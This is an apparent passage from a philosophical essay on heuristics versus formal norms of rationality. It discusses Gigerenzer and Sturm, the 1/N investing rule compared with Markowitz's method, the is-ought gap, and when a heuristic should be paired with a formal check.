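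The tax law sets no standard for people it does not cover, whereas the utilitarian principle, if correct, applies even to people who should never use it to decide. We therefore have to ask both whether a formal norm covers a case and whether the reasoner should use it there. Savage's restriction to small worlds concerns the first question. Where nobody can list the outcomes, expected utility may not apply even as a standard.

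Gigerenzer and Sturm accept that the objection has some force when a heuristic gives up accuracy to save effort. But they argue that the distinction between justification and application "breaks down" when a heuristic is at least as accurate as the optimising strategy. If 1/N solves the problem that Markowitz's method was designed to solve, they see little point in saying that the method is still justified within some formal system.

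The ethical parallel suggests that this goes too far. Someone might decide whether to tell each lie by estimating its effect on everyone's happiness, but always underestimate how often people will find out. A friend who never lies would cause more happiness. This is a less-is-more effect in ethics, since the friend's rule uses less information and gives better results. The example is a good argument against calculating, but not against utilitarianism, because "better results" here means more happiness.

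The investor's case is similar. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that 1/N ranked first on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio. Certainty-equivalent return is based on expected utility, so the first-place ranking counts against always optimising, but not against expected utility as a standard.

Formal norms do not supply every measure of success, however. Researchers score take-the-best by counting correct answers, which requires no theory of utility. Gigerenzer and Sturm say they judge the heuristic by ordinary goals such as accuracy. But a count of correct answers treats all errors alike. Suppose one rule is right about 95 patients in 100 and misses five heart attacks, while another is right about 90 and sends ten healthy people for a needless test. The second rule is probably better, and to explain why, we need utilities to weigh the two kinds of error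 by how bad they are.

### Whether psychology can supply norms

Gigerenzer and Sturm use the empirical comparison between 1/N and Markowitz's method to draw a conclusion about what investors should do. They are defending a form of *naturalism*, the view that science can answer questions philosophers regard as their own. In 1969, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed replacing the theory of knowledge with psychology. Gigerenzer and Sturm agree with critics that this would change the subject from how people should reason to how they do. In their more limited naturalism, they derive norms from evidence in some domains and leave the standard rules of logic and probability unchanged in others.

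The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describing Sturm's research, lists four ways in which psychologists evaluate or improve reasoning. They may make a norm easier to learn, as the teachers of natural frequencies did. They may argue that violating one norm is rational by another, as Oaksford and Chater did for Wason's cards. They may ask which norm people should apply to a task, as in part of the dispute about Linda. Or they may argue that a norm is justified only in certain domains. Only the last would undermine the view that norms hold regardless of what people are reasoning about. Much of the psychological evidence therefore does not affect the validity of formal norms, even where it changes our opinion of the people who violate them.

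Elqayam and Evans doubt that evidence can support norms at all. They rely on David Hume's observation that a statement about what ought to be does not follow from statements about what is. People naturally fear heights, for example, but it doesn't follow that they should avoid aeroplanes. That conclusion would need the further premise that people should obey their natural fears, and that premise is false.

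The problem is worst when psychologists have to choose between competing norms. In the selection task, Oaksford and Chater supported an information-based norm because it fits most people's choices. Keith Stanovich and Richard West supported classical logic because the most able participants tend to give the logical answer, although these were only about 10% to 20% of those tested. More experiments could not settle this, because the two sides first have to decide whose choices count as evidence. Stanovich and West later gave up this way of arguing. Oaksford and Chater have a stronger case when they use probability theory only to explain people's choices.

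Elqayam and Evans think that Gigerenzer's approach also invites an inference from "is" to "ought". But they distinguish two kinds of "ought", and the distinction helps him. "Poverty should not exist" is *evaluative*. "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" is *directive*, and tells drivers how to get where they want to go. Elqayam and Evans object only to the evaluative kind. Gigerenzer and Sturm start from the idea that rationality means finding suitable means to one's ends, so we can set out their case for 1/N as a directive:

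1. The investor wants the best return she can get, allowing for risk.
2. With fifty funds and ten years of data, 1/N is likely to serve this end better than Markowitz's method.
3. If one of two methods serves a person's ends better, she ought to prefer it.
4. So she ought to prefer 1/N to Markowitz's method.

This argument does not violate Hume's rule, because the third premise already contains an "ought". The evidence supports only the second premise, and no experiment establishes the third, so Gigerenzer and Sturm are wrong to say that what is normatively required here no longer depends on "armchair thinking".

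In the master's thesis *Deliberating in the world*, Koomen (2024) similarly concludes that Gigerenzer fails to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Koomen objects that both Simon and Gigerenzer treat efficient computation as an obvious mark of rationality without explaining why. Simon at least conceded that there can be "no ought's from is's alone".

The investor's ends also affect which method succeeds. The certainty-equivalent return of a portfolio is

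average return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose two methods produce portfolios with these returns:

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent, bold investor (γ = 0.5) | Certainty equivalent, cautious investor (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 6% | 15% | 5.4% | **2.6%** |
| Optimising | 8% | 25% | **6.4%** | −1.4% |

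The bold investor should optimise and the cautious one should split her money equally, even though they agree about all the financial facts. So we can't derive a norm for investors from the returns alone.

A person's ends matter even more for the *default heuristic*, which is to do nothing if someone else has set a default. Gigerenzer and Sturm cite 2003 figures in which 99.9% of people in France were potential organ donors, compared with 16% in the United Kingdom. French law counted people as donors unless they opted out, while British law required them to opt in. Gigerenzer and Sturm think the heuristic works well if the people who set the default share the values of those who follow it. To judge whether it worked well in either country, we would have to know what people wanted to happen to their organs.

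Psychology can therefore supply norms only when combined with claims about what people want or ought to want. The account of Sturm's research calls this "cooperative" naturalism, as opposed to "replacement" naturalism. Sturm took the same view in the interview with Polonioli, saying that scientists who study reasoning already make assumptions about the nature of rationality that their methods cannot test.

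### Whether the two kinds of rule can share in advice

Advice might be the difficult level because two methods compete for the same time and money. A standard and a method can coexist, since we use the standard to judge a decision and the method to make it. But someone told both to "stop at the first cue that distinguishes the options" and to "use all the evidence" for a single decision still doesn't know what to do, because the two instructions are incompatible.

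However, a person could follow different rules in different decisions, and even Gigerenzer and Sturm recommend this. Two thirds of the economists in the study of PSA tests had not weighed the pros and cons of having one, and had done what their doctor or wife told them. Gigerenzer and Sturm do not think this is always a mistake, but they advise weighing the pros and cons carefully where doctors fear lawsuits, have no time to read the research and get their information from drug companies.

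Formal norms can also be useful in other kinds of advice. Elqayam and Evans, who want to keep norms out of basic research, accept them when the aim is to help people. They cite evidence that teaching probability theory is an effective therapy for problem gamblers, though it is unclear whether gamblers' false beliefs about chance cause their gambling or only excuse it afterwards.

A person can also use the two kinds of rule for different steps of the same decision. Suppose a saver's pension plan offers five funds that all track the same share index and one fund of government bonds. If she follows 1/N, she puts 83% of her money in shares. If the plan had instead offered one share fund and five identical bond funds, she would have put 17% in shares. She could build the same portfolios from either list, so by any norm of consistency she should not choose so differently. She can notice this without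 estimating any returns. Consistency does not determine the right mix, but she could count each type of investment once and apply 1/N again, which would put half her money in shares and half in bonds.

An investor can combine the two kinds of rule in a single calculation. Yuan and Zhou's mixture of 1/N and the minimum-variance portfolio did at least as well as 1/N or Markowitz's method alone. A computer did the optimising, so the result is better evidence about advice for investors with software than about reasoning in one's head.

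Sturm's doubt is therefore reasonable for rules that are alternatives for the same step, but too pessimistic if it extends to procedures that use different rules for different steps. He might reply that deciding which rule to use at which step still takes the kind of judgment Kant described. That is true, but people who rely only on heuristics need such judgment too.

### What a mixed procedure would have to achieve

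A natural proposal is to use a heuristic first and add a formal check when the stakes are high. Whether this helps depends on the quality of the check. Let h be the share of the heuristic's answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the check corrects, and f the share of correct answers that it spoils. If each error loses L and each check costs c, then

expected gain from checking = L × (h × d − (1 − h) × f) − c

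Suppose the heuristic is wrong 10% of the time, the check corrects 60% of its errors, and each check costs 3.

| Correct answers the check spoils | Errors with the check | Checking is worthwhile if an error loses more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 50 |
| 5% | 8.5% | 200 |
| 8% | 11.2% | never worthwhile |

In the last row, the check makes errors more common, so it does more harm as the stakes rise. An investor with fifty funds and ten years of data would probably be in this position if she replaced her equal split with the one Markowitz's method recommended. The doctor's subtraction is a much safer check, because it makes her credences more accurate whichever disease the patient has. "Check when it matters" is therefore incomplete advice, because the check must also correct more errors than it introduces.

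The prediction contests and teaching experiments do not provide the numbers needed for this formula. The contests mostly compared one method with another, and most of the teaching experiments compared people with and without training. The forecasting module came closest to a mixed procedure, but the experiment tested all of the module's lessons together.

A better trial would randomly assign people to use the heuristic alone, the formal method alone, or the heuristic followed by the check. The researchers would choose the measure of success beforehand and score everyone on new cases. They would also record each answer before and after the check, because d and f could both be large while the overall error rate hardly changed. Small benefits would be hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 8.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need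 about 5,800 independent decisions in each group.

The trial would also have to test whether people check at the right times. A saver who hasn't noticed that her five share funds are identical has no reason to check her equal split. Researchers could mix ordinary cases with cases where the heuristic fails, without telling participants which are which, and vary the penalty for errors.

Finally, the researchers would have to find out whether people keep using the procedure. Koomen, following the philosopher Jennifer Morton, suggests treating the norms of rationality as habits and judging them by how well they serve a person's ends over many decisions. Koomen adds that using heuristics perfectly may be mentally demanding. Every condition about when to check makes the procedure harder to remember, so a cruder rule, such as checking the list of funds once a year, might do more good than a more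 refined one that people abandon after a month.
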